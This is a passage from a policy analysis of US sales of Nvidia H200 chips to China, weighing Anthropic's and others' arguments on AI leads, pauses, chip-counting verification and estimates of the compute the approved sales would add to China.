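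These results help explain why safety-minded advocates don't want a Chinese developer to be first. They also mean that the leader has to use the extra year well, for example by repairing vulnerable software, preparing defences against biological attack or finding safety methods that others will adopt. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods. The leader also has to protect its models from theft, which could wipe out the lead.

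### Agreements and counting chips

In early 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier, and one in China. Whether the Chinese company kept up would depend on how many chips it could get. Keeping the number of these companies small could make an agreement easier, since fewer would have to accept the rules and fewer could break them.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines this idea mathematically. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, which supports denying chips to newcomers. But greater enmity between teams can also make a disaster more likely. Denying chips to China may therefore reduce one danger and increase the other, and a government cannot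 determine from the model alone which effect is larger.

Amodei's plan for an agreement begins with a coalition of democracies, without China. Members would share chips and chip-making machines, withhold them from adversaries, and coordinate their rules on AI's risks. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and he hopes the whole world eventually would. Access to chips is one reward for joining, so China would have less reason to join if it could already buy them. The plan depends on China wanting the chips enough to change its behaviour, and Beijing's 2026 restrictions on H200 purchases are some evidence that it does not.

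Any agreement also needs a way to catch cheating, and chips are among the few parts of AI development that an inspector can count. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compared them with the uranium that governments track to limit nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories of high-end chips, use software on the chips to locate them, and confirm that owners have retired obsolete ones.

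Counting a developer's chips can show the limits of what it could have trained. At 40% of their rated speed, a thousand H200s would need about six months to train the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier. An inspector who knows that a site has only a thousand H200s can therefore be fairly confident that nobody there has trained such a model from scratch in the past month.

But the inspector would have to know about every site, because a developer could divide the work or move it to undeclared chips. A chip's location also doesn't show what work it is doing. A treaty that allowed companies to run existing models but restricted the training of new ones would need records, trusted by both governments, of what the chips had computed.

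Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking chips mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states, a goal they think all governments share. The same methods could help verify a US-China agreement, but the need for verification does not clearly support a ban on sales. A licensed H200 at a known address is easier to count than a smuggled H100 or a Huawei chip that never appeared in an American company's records. Verification is a good reason to require location checks on any chips Washington allows into China, but it justifies refusing the sales only if Beijing would reject the checks or buyers could evade them.

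### If AI begins to do AI research

Amodei believes a gap in compute will soon matter more than it does now. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that current AI might be only one or two years from building the next generation by itself. A laboratory today is short of skilled people as well as chips. Once AI systems can do the research, a laboratory's chips will limit both how many of these systems it can put to work and how many experiments they can run.

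Suppose an American developer has ten times the compute of a Chinese one, and both have AI systems that are equally good at research. The American company could run ten times as many of these AI researchers. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so its progress would be less than ten times faster. But even if speed rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, the American company would move about three times as fast. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei allowed that a temporary lead could become a lasting one in this way. Anthropic went further in its 2026 paper, writing that an advantage in compute "compounds" into better methods and then into a durable lead.

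This belief takes away the main reassurance of people who would sell chips because they expect AI to progress gradually. It also makes timing more important. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but he called that period almost irrelevant because he expected the critical years by 2030. For the same reason, he was less immediately worried about Chinese companies renting chips abroad. The owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at once, while a company that owns its chips can train one model after another.

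Rapid automated research also makes a pause harder to carry out. The leader would have to stop when its systems were improving fastest, giving up far more progress than in an ordinary six months. A rival might also automate its own research and double its speed, as in the third row of the table. A six-month pause would then use up an entire twelve-month lead. Safety-minded advocates who expect this acceleration therefore have more reason to want a large lead, but less reason to trust that anyone would use it to slow down.

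### Anthropic's interest in the controls

Anthropic has a commercial motive for opposing chip sales to China, as Nvidia does for supporting them. Anthropic trains and sells its own models, so it can benefit when Chinese competitors have fewer chips. In its preferred scenario for 2028, Chinese AI companies do not compete for customers outside a small group of autocracies. American developers might also find chips cheaper or easier to get if manufacturers made fewer for China.

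Anthropic has little Chinese business to lose. Testifying to the Senate for the company in December 2025, Tarun Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most significant factor Washington could control in the contest with China. He also said that in September 2025 Anthropic had become the only leading AI company to bar businesses majority-owned by organisations in China and other restricted regions, wherever they operate. The ban cost Anthropic some revenue but also left it less exposed to Chinese retaliation.

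Anthropic's position carries other commercial risks. Nvidia is a major investor in the company, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) noted in its report on Amodei's remarks in Davos. Two months earlier, Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026). Amodei still compared his investor's sales to arming North Korea, which a chief executive who cared only about his next round of funding would probably have avoided.

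Amodei's essays can be used to answer the charge of self-interest. He wrote in January 2025 that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and that he wanted China to share in AI's benefits for science and medicine but not to gain military dominance. He also supports compulsory tests that could block Anthropic's own models. That support is better evidence of his sincerity than his statements about China, although a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small one.

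People outside Anthropic accept large parts of its argument, but several of the figures that support it most directly, including the 12-to-24-month lead, are Anthropic's own projections. Congress should treat them with the same caution as Nvidia's forecasts about Huawei.

### The objection that denial feeds the race

Others who fear an AI catastrophe think this approach makes one more likely. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, make conflict more likely and crowd out cooperation, even if no real race had begun. A commentary in Fortune, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, makes a similar criticism of Amodei, saying he has emphasised safety at home while stoking "a narrative of an arms race abroad".

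Withholding chips gives Beijing American actions, as well as words, to react to. Suppose American officials deny China chips and then propose that both countries pause and let inspectors into their data centres. Chinese officials can read in Amodei's essay that controls might give the United States and its allies a "commanding and long-lasting lead". They could reasonably suspect that the pause was meant to make that lead permanent, and that inspectors would look for ways to tighten the controls. If they refuse, hide their data centres and spend more on domestic chips, Americans will take this as proof that China is racing and that the United States must go faster.

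*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one country comes close to a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals will fear for their survival and may sabotage its projects through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could keep either side from trying to dominate the other. On their account, China would try to prevent the unipolar world that Amodei prefers. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that rivals make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency into them. This would require the two governments to communicate reliably while competing.

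In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz supports export controls but doubts that an "aggressively adversarial framing" will lead to good outcomes. He also objects that Amodei commits himself to racing and rules out stronger action. A government could follow this advice by withholding chips while offering talks and sharing safety research, but Beijing might not care much about the friendlier language while the chips stayed blocked.

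Amodei doubted that a more conciliatory approach would achieve much. His understanding was that earlier American delegations, which he had not been part of, had found little Chinese interest in AI safety. He thought that only very strong evidence of danger would persuade two hostile powers to stop, and that safety advocates should make finding it their first task. He still wanted the United States to try, and suggested that treaties might make things 10% safer. Anthropic adds that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead.

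The evidence is too limited to settle the question. In November 2024, with strict chip controls in force, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the controls did not prevent every agreement. But neither leader had to accept inspections or give up any AI systems, so this is weak evidence of whether they could have agreed on something more demanding. Relaxing the controls later did not produce obvious goodwill either, since Beijing responded by restricting purchases of both the H20 and the H200.

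The dissenters also make a stronger case that hostility is harmful than that selling chips is beneficial. Washington can sell H200s and keep racing, and more compute in China could speed up development in both countries. Sales would do more for safety if Washington asked for something in return, such as outside testing of the most capable Chinese models. The January 2026 rule sets no conditions on how Chinese developers test the models they train.

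## Whether selling contradicts the belief that AI decides national power

China hawks and safety-minded advocates mostly argue the sales are a mistake. Some critics go further and say the sales contradict the administration's stated beliefs. In December 2025 Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, warned that the H200 decision was "possibly decisive in the AI race", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Matt Pottinger told Congress a month later that the sales would damage the administration's own goal of winning that race (BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*).

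The Steady State and Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, saw a "fundamental contradiction" between the administration's rhetoric on national security and its policies. Bonnie Jenkins, a former under secretary of state for arms control, wrote that Americans were building data centres at record pace to stay ahead of China while handing China chips. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, accused David Sacks of the same contradiction. Sacks had said the United States should expect to lose its place as the world's leading country if it lost the AI race to China, yet he wanted Nvidia to be free to sell Chinese companies all but its latest generation of chips.

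### The argument and its four premises

Written out in steps, the charge runs as follows:

1. AI capability decides national power.
2. Compute is a main input to AI capability.
3. The sales raise China's compute substantially.
4. No gain to the United States outweighs that increase.

Therefore, a government that believed AI decides national power would not sell.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. If AI is one useful technology among many, the sales are closer to ordinary trade. If clever design matters more than compute, or if the sales add little to what China already has, they do little harm. If selling chips strengthens the United States more than it strengthens China, a government that believes in AI's importance has a reason to sell. The charge also requires officials to accept the last three premises. Officials who wrongly doubt one of them may still be sincere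 in their belief about AI.

Jensen Huang rejects the premise that AI decides national power, or at least that being first does. Woodhouse recalls that Huang asked on CNN in 2025, "Does it really matter who gets there first?", and said he thought it didn't. Huang therefore doesn't contradict himself by selling chips to China, but officials who call AI dominance a national security imperative can't use this defence.

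Some analysts put less weight on compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. That can be true even if compute is a main input, because a country short of chips can still progress, only more slowly. The administration would also struggle to argue that compute matters less, since its AI Action Plan calls advanced compute essential.

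The premise that the sales add substantially to China's compute depends on how many chips are sold. The Carnegie Endowment thought that selling millions of H200s could upend the race, while limited shipments would have far less dramatic effects. The premise also depends on what China would have had otherwise. According to CEPA's *US Chips and China*, the White House assumes it can shape China's technological rise but cannot stop it, while Congress still thinks denial can work. If Chinese companies could replace most of the missing H200s with Huawei chips, smuggled chips or rented ones, the sales would add much less compute than the H200s themselves provide.

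Most defenders reject the premise that no American gain outweighs the harm. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) says the sales benefit the United States by taking money from Chinese chipmakers, paying for American research and keeping Chinese AI companies reliant on American technology. Sacks makes this argument only for older chips. When he defended the H20 decision, he stressed that it did not cover the "latest and greatest" chips (Bloomberg Law, *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs*, 2025). He told The Daily Wire that a country wins a technology race by having the biggest ecosystem, but that the newest chips would give China too much of an advantage (*Will President Trump Sell Advanced AI Chips to China*). His claims about ecosystem size and the newest chips are compatible if selling an older chip hurts Huawei nearly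 as much as selling a new one but helps Chinese AI developers much less.

Four days after Trump approved sales of the H200 to China, Sacks said that China had understood the strategy and was "rejecting our chips". According to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), he was no longer certain that the strategy would work. If China refuses the chips, both the harm and the benefit of selling them disappear, so a refusal doesn't show that either side was right about the trade-off.

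### Four decisions and five explanations

The sales might be consistent with the doctrine in several ways, or officials might have no consistent policy. Three decisions help test these explanations: Washington allowed the H200, refused Blackwell, and restricted remote access in November 2026. Trump's Fox News interview that month, given while he was attending a summit in Shenzhen, is also evidence. He said he would allow Blackwell sales "in two years or three years", because American companies would "have something else" by then. He called the H200 "sort of semi-obsolete" and said Blackwell chips would be obsolete in another year. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* notes that his term ends in January 2029, so a successor would be in office by the later of his two dates.

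| Explanation | H200 allowed | Blackwell refused | Remote access restricted | Blackwell in two or three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance means market share | Expected | Not expected | Not expected | Expected sooner |
| AI matters, but no decisive moment is near | Expected | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Expected |
| A fixed lag behind the newest chip is safe | Expected | Expected until the lag has passed | Expected for newer chips | Expected, if the lag is long |
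| Chips are a bargaining counter | Expected, for a price | Expected until China pays enough | Expected as pressure | Expected as an offer |
| Factions or access decide | Depends who prevails | Depends who prevails | Depends who prevails | Expected to change |

The pursuit of market share probably explains why some officials wanted to sell chips to China, but it doesn't explain the limits they set on sales. A government that cared only about market share would sell the best chip it could. It would also welcome Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia, since their engineers would still be writing software for American hardware. It wouldn't take a 25% cut, which ITIF criticised for making the chips less attractive. Trump's refusal to sell Blackwell chips is even harder to explain this way. In November 2025 he said of the most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other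 than the United States". According to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*, Nvidia had just announced that it would ship 260,000 Blackwell chips to South Korea, which a government seeking market share would have welcomed.

**No decisive moment soon.** Officials who expect AI to matter greatly, but gradually, can accept China having some compute now. Trump's remark fits this view well, because a president who expected AI to settle the balance of power by 2028 would be unlikely to plan to release Blackwell chips at about that time. The view explains the restrictions less well, because it gives officials a reason to allow sales but no particular reason to refuse Blackwell or to restrict remote access in November 2026. Officials may have become more worried during that year. BIS (2026) announced the remote-access rule as a measure on "super intelligence (SI) chips",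 a label for hardware already on sale, so the name is little evidence of when officials expect superintelligence.

If chips are a bargaining counter, permissions should bring concessions, and restrictions should come and go with negotiations. The H20 was part of the 2025 trade talks, and some China hawks assumed at the time that Washington wanted something from Beijing in return, according to Phenomenal World (2025). The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The timing looks like pressure, but there was little sign of a bargain. Early accounts of the meeting did not give a start date even for tariff cuts that the two countries had already negotiated, as NDTV reported. The rule also endangered a trade truce due to expire on 10 January and China's suspension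 of its export ban on gallium and other minerals. Almost any decision can be explained as bargaining, because a permission can be counted as an offer and a refusal as pressure. The explanation therefore needs evidence of what Washington asked for and received.

If officials have no single view, policy should change when a different department or adviser gains influence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although BIS writes export rules. The law firm WilmerHale read the phrase as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

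Access to Trump may also have mattered. The Business Times pointed out that the administration approved the H200 only weeks after Huang met him. But Huang also wanted permission to sell Blackwell, and Trump kept refusing even while pressing Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang. Factions explain the sudden remote-access rule better than the other accounts do, but they explain the Blackwell refusal less well, because it lasted through at least a year of changes in who had influence.

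### How a fixed lag would work

The idea of staying a set distance ahead comes closest to fitting all four pieces of evidence. The administration justified the H200 decision partly on the grounds that the chip was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* calls this approach "strategic obsolescence," in which Washington sells China powerful but outdated chips and keeps the newest for American use.

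However, the administration has not kept to one lag. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, so in December 2025 the chip was roughly what American companies had been buying 18 months earlier. By mid-2025 they were buying Blackwell chips in quantity. An 18-month lag would have allowed Blackwell sales to China around the end of 2026. Trump's "two years or three years" would delay them until late 2028 or late 2029, a lag of roughly three and a half to four and a half years.

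Counting generations doesn't settle the matter either. When Trump approved the H200, it was one generation behind the best chip on sale and two behind the then unreleased Rubin. By November 2026 Rubin was Nvidia's leading family, with Blackwell one generation behind. Blackwell therefore already qualified if a gap of one generation is enough, but if China must stay two behind, it has to wait for Rubin's successor. That would arrive around 2028 if Nvidia releases a generation every two years, which is close to the earlier of Trump's dates. *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (Times of Oman, 2026) reported a firmer refusal on 30 November, although Trump may have been ruling out sales only for now.

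How long a lag lasts, and how much faster it leaves American chips, depends on how quickly Nvidia releases new ones:

lag in time = generations behind × time between generations

speed gap = (speed gain per generation)^(generations behind)

The B200 has about 2.27 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H200. If every generation brought the same gain, the two ways of setting a lag would work out like this:

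| Time between generations | A lag of two generations | A lag of 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 4 years; American chips 5.2 times as fast | 0.75 generations; about 1.9 times as fast |
| One year | 2 years; American chips 5.2 times as fast | 1.5 generations; about 3.4 times as fast |

If Nvidia releases new generations twice as often, a two-generation lag shrinks from four years to two, but each American chip keeps the same speed advantage. With a lag fixed at 18 months, the speed advantage grows. Officials who want time to prepare for what China might do with a chip should therefore set the lag in months or years. Setting it in generations suits officials who care more about the speed of each chip.

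Neither kind of lag limits how much compute China can assemble, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. The January 2026 rule therefore also needed its 50% cap. A fixed lag also compares a chip only with what Americans have, and a chip that is nearly obsolete in the United States can still be a large improvement for a Chinese developer. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said that the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China.

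A lag in chips also does not produce an equal lag in AI. The Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal* put American chips one to two years ahead of China's, but cited Sacks's estimate that the lead in generative AI was closer to six months. If the lead in AI decides national power, officials cannot assume that an 18-month lag in chips protects that lead.

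The remote-access rule only partly fits a fixed-lag policy. Without such a rule, a Chinese company could escape the lag by renting the newest chips abroad. Such rentals appeared to be lawful until November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), though BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule had always covered them. So for most of the period, the US withheld Blackwell chips from buyers in China but did not clearly stop Chinese companies from using them in Malaysia.

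The new rule also goes further than a lag would require, because it covers the H200, which a policy concerned only with the age of chips would have left out. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if a data centre will give a company with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million TPP, which equals about 333 B200s or 758 H200s.

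Together, the decisions look like a loose preference for selling old chips and keeping new ones. Trump seems to decide how long to hold a chip back, and whichever officials prevail seem to decide the details.

### What the sales can reveal about belief

People act on several beliefs and wishes at once, so one action rarely reveals a single belief. A simple model shows when a chip sale does. Suppose officials put a value on leading in AI. They expect a sale to lower the chance of leading in one way, by giving China compute, and to raise it in another, by weakening Huawei. The sale may also bring unrelated gains, such as money or a trade concession. They should sell if:

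(rise in chance × value of leading) + unrelated gains > fall in chance × value of leading

If a chip sale brings no gains unrelated to AI leadership, the value of leading does not affect whether to sell. Suppose an official thinks a sale would lower the US chance of leading by two percentage points by helping Chinese AI developers, but raise it by three by weakening Huawei. That official should sell whether AI decides national power or matters only a little. Selling to weaken Huawei is therefore not evidence that officials doubt AI's importance.

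The result changes if the sale does nothing to weaken Huawei and Washington sells for other reasons. Suppose Washington gains $10 billion from the sale, but its chance of leading in AI falls by two percentage points. The sale is worthwhile if leading is worth $100 billion, since the expected loss is $2 billion, but not if leading is worth $1 trillion, since the expected loss is then $20 billion. A government that believes AI decides national power should value leading at far more than $1 trillion. The charge of contradiction is therefore much stronger when Washington sells chips for a share of the revenue or for Chinese purchases of farm goods than when it sells them to hold back Huawei.

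Even then, the government is made up of many people, and the official who calls AI decisive in a strategy document may have no say over licences. The president may not follow a settled theory at all. A columnist in the Hindustan Times, who defends trade-offs in chip policy, writes that Trump "invents China policy daily out of his hip pocket". If so, his decisions would be poor evidence of what he believes from one month to the next.

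Public statements can also mislead. Woodhouse points out that technology investors and companies have used the Chinese threat to argue against regulating AI, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the threat whatever they believe. Officials who oppose regulation have a similar reason. But the administration kept refusing to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips in China even though Huang had pushed for permission, which is some evidence that officials do think advanced compute matters.

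### The facts in dispute

The sales do not logically contradict the doctrine. Whether they weaken the US lead in AI, which is the doctrine's goal, depends partly on how much compute they add beyond what Chinese companies could make, smuggle or rent. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that withdrawing the H200 licences and enforcing controls on smuggling and remote access would raise America's compute advantage in 2027 from six times China's total to twelve. The estimate covers all three measures together, so the share due to the H200 licences could be large or small.

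The answer also depends on how far extra compute shortens the American lead in models, whether Nvidia's sales take business from Huawei or only supply customers that Huawei cannot serve, and whether BIS can enforce its limits on buyers. The remaining question, raised by Rhodium Group, is whether AI that builds its own successors without human help will give the front-runner a decisive lead, as Anthropic and many hawks expect, or whether its effects will spread gradually, which is closer to Huang's view.

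## How much computing power the sales would add

If all of them are H200s, the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 would give China about as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined arithmetic speed of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s (the match with the number of approved chips is a coincidence). An H200 calculates exactly as fast as an H100. Nvidia's 2026 output is equal to about 23 million H100s, so the approved chips would make up less than 4% of it.

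### The H200 beside newer chips and Huawei's

The specifications below come from Nvidia, Epoch AI and, for Huawei's 910C, Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025). Total processing performance (TPP) is calculated from each chip's speed. Rubin's value is approximate because it is based on Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia's and Huawei's chips.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Release |
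|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 | 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4,800 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 288 | 8,000 | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 288 | 22,000 | second half of 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 128 | 3,200 | 2024 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 | due late 2026 |

On paper, the H200 has 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C. The difference in use is probably larger. The 910C's total processing performance (TPP) is 76% of the H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only about 60% as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025).

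Huawei's newer 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C. Huawei made the arithmetic part of the chip smaller, and Epoch AI thinks it did so to get more working chips out of Chinese factories. The 950DT has faster memory, so it may still be better for running models.

Blackwell chips' speed advantage over the H200 depends on the length of the numbers a developer uses. The H200 can use numbers as short as 8 bits, while Blackwell chips can also use 4-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers, a Blackwell B300 does the work of about 2.3 H200s. If a developer can switch to 4-bit numbers without making the model worse, the B300 does the work of nearly seven. By TPP, a B300 equals 3.4 H200s. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025) cites industry experts who told the think tank that companies were not yet getting Blackwell's full 4-bit speed in training.

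Using 8-bit speed to compare costs, the Institute for Progress estimated that a Chinese developer could build a training cluster of H200s as powerful as an American cluster of B300s for about 50% more money. At the time, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on chips of the H200's generation, which supports the claim that the H200 was not obsolete when Trump approved it. The cost gap has presumably grown since Nvidia began shipping Rubin, which has nearly nine times the H200's TPP.

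### What the approved chips could train

The following example is arithmetic and does not describe any real training run. It assumes that each H200 performs 989 trillion operations a second at full speed, that developers achieve 40% of that speed, and that a run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

operations = number of chips × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million

Ten thousand H200s would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025).

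| H200s | What the number represents | Operations in 100 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Roughly what each of several large Chinese companies had obtained by autumn 2026 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Slightly less than Llama 3.1 405B |
| 150,000 | BIS's approval for Tencent | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | About the same as Grok 4 |
| 600,000 | The chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | About four times Grok 4 |
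| 880,000 | All the chips BIS had approved by May | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | About six times Grok 4 |

The chips that had reached each of these companies could support a training run that would have been impressive in 2024. Tencent's full allowance could support one that would have been at the frontier in mid-2025. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the largest training runs have grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run would need nearly 4 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026, more than all the approved chips could perform in 100 days.

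Nobody could use all 880,000 chips for one model. The total includes AMD chips as well as H200s, and BIS divided it among many buyers, who would put the chips in separate data centres. Keeping 40% of full speed also gets harder as a cluster grows, because the chips spend more time waiting for each other. But a developer that trained with 8-bit numbers could get up to twice as many operations from the same chips.

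Companies also need chips for work other than final training runs. The Carnegie Endowment noted that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research rather than for training its released models or running them for customers. A Chinese company that divided its compute the same way would have well under half of its H200s left for a final training run.

### Estimates of the American advantage

The Institute for Progress made the most detailed estimate of how H200 sales would affect the American lead in compute. Counting only chips made in 2026, it expected the United States to get 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China if China got no American chips through exports or smuggling. The lower figure uses Blackwell chips' 8-bit speed, and the higher one uses their 4-bit speed.

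The Institute for Progress then worked through nine scenarios for exports. If Washington set no limit on the number of chips sold, the American advantage would fall to between 1.3 and 4.0 times on 8-bit speed, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times on 4-bit speed, depending mainly on how much Chinese companies wanted to buy. The institute assumed that Beijing would provide up to $15 billion in subsidies and that some smuggling of Blackwell chips would continue. In some scenarios, it also assumed that Nvidia would make fewer Blackwell chips for American customers to make more H200s for China.

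It had studied the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip for China with about half the B300's performance, in an earlier report. It estimated that the American advantage, measured by TPP, would be 31 times without exports. Sales of the B30A would have cut that to 4.0 times in a cautious scenario and put China slightly ahead in an aggressive one. Trump's refusal to allow Blackwell sales therefore seems to matter more for the compute gap than his approval of the H200, though the estimated ranges for the two chips overlap.

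According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Progress expected China to buy more than two million chips in a year if Washington imposed no restrictions. After BIS issued its January rule, with the 50% cap, the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to one million.

The Council on Foreign Relations compared Huawei's production with Nvidia's. Its assumptions were generous to Huawei, including production of two million chips in 2026, twice the Council's central estimate. Even so, Huawei would make only about 4% as much compute as Nvidia that year. Adding three million H200s, equal to about 9% of Nvidia's output, would give China more compute in 2026 than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. On these figures, the sales would cut the rest of the world's lead over China in new compute from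 about 25 times to about seven.

Epoch AI's production figures allow the same calculation for the chips BIS actually approved. Nvidia's output is about 26 times Huawei's. If China received 880,000 H200s, its new supply would double and everyone else's would shrink slightly, so the ratio would fall to about 13. If China received only about 90,000, the number Nvidia appears to have sold based on its latest quarterly revenue, the ratio would be about 24.

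| Estimate | What it compares | Without sales | With sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, H200 | New compute in the US and China, 2026 | 21–49 | 1.3–6.7, with no limit on numbers |
| Institute for Progress, B30A | New compute in the US and China, 2026 | 31 | 4.0 to slightly below 1 |
| From the Council on Foreign Relations' figures | Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2026 | about 25 | about 7, with 3 million H200s |
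| From Epoch AI's figures | Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2026 | about 26 | about 13, with 880,000 H200s |

These ratios cover one year's chips, and the US advantage in total accumulated chips is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. China's total includes chips bought before the controls tightened and chips smuggled in since, both of which studies of Huawei's production leave out. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled chips at about 660,000 H100-equivalents, or a third of China's total.

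Since 660,000 is a third of the total, China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about five million, a quarter of the world's total. That implies a world total of about 20 million, so a 10% share for China would also be two million. Chinese official data give a lower number. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports that a Chinese industry conference put national capacity in June 2025 at 788 billion billion 16-bit operations a second, equal to about 800,000 H100s. The official count probably doesn't include many smuggled chips, and China also added capacity in the second half of the year.

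If all 880,000 had arrived at the end of 2025, China's stock would have grown by 44%, and the American advantage would have fallen from about seven times to about five. Without large sales to China or smuggling, the American advantage in accumulated chips should rise towards the higher ratios in the table, because recent sales make up most of the total. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, chips sold in the past 12 months make up around 60% of all the compute sold so far.

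Earlier estimates based on known data centres gave China a larger share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75% of the computing performance it could document was in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. It also noted that companies can rent chips remotely, so a data centre's location does not determine who uses it. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds because outsiders cannot verify many of the sites. According to Tao, RAND put the American lead in large clusters at up to tenfold.

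CNAS estimated that the January rule could more than triple China's supply of new chips, but it expected much lower Chinese production than Epoch AI's later figures suggest. Epoch AI's count includes many Huawei chips that depend on stockpiled foreign memory or use slower Chinese memory. A lower estimate of Chinese production would make the American chips look more important.

The Institute for Progress and the Council on Foreign Relations both opposed the sales, and both assumed that imported chips would add to Huawei's output without replacing any of it. If Huawei made fewer chips because its customers bought H200s, China's total computing power would rise by less. Either way, Chinese production is small beside Nvidia's, and the studies' estimates of its relative size are within a few percentage points of each other.

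### Whether compute is what Chinese developers lack

Chinese developers have said for years that they need more compute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek has repeatedly called a lack of compute its main constraint, including in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. In that paper, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge partly to using less compute in training.

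Lin Junyang of Alibaba said at a January 2026 meeting that OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to research on its next models, while Alibaba used most of its compute just to serve customers. At the same meeting, he gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of taking the lead. When BIS restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. Losing rented chips would matter much less to Tencent if it had enough of its own.

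Spending could also reflect a shortage of chips. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and the Council on Foreign Relations blamed the difference mainly on export controls. But Chinese companies also have less revenue. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

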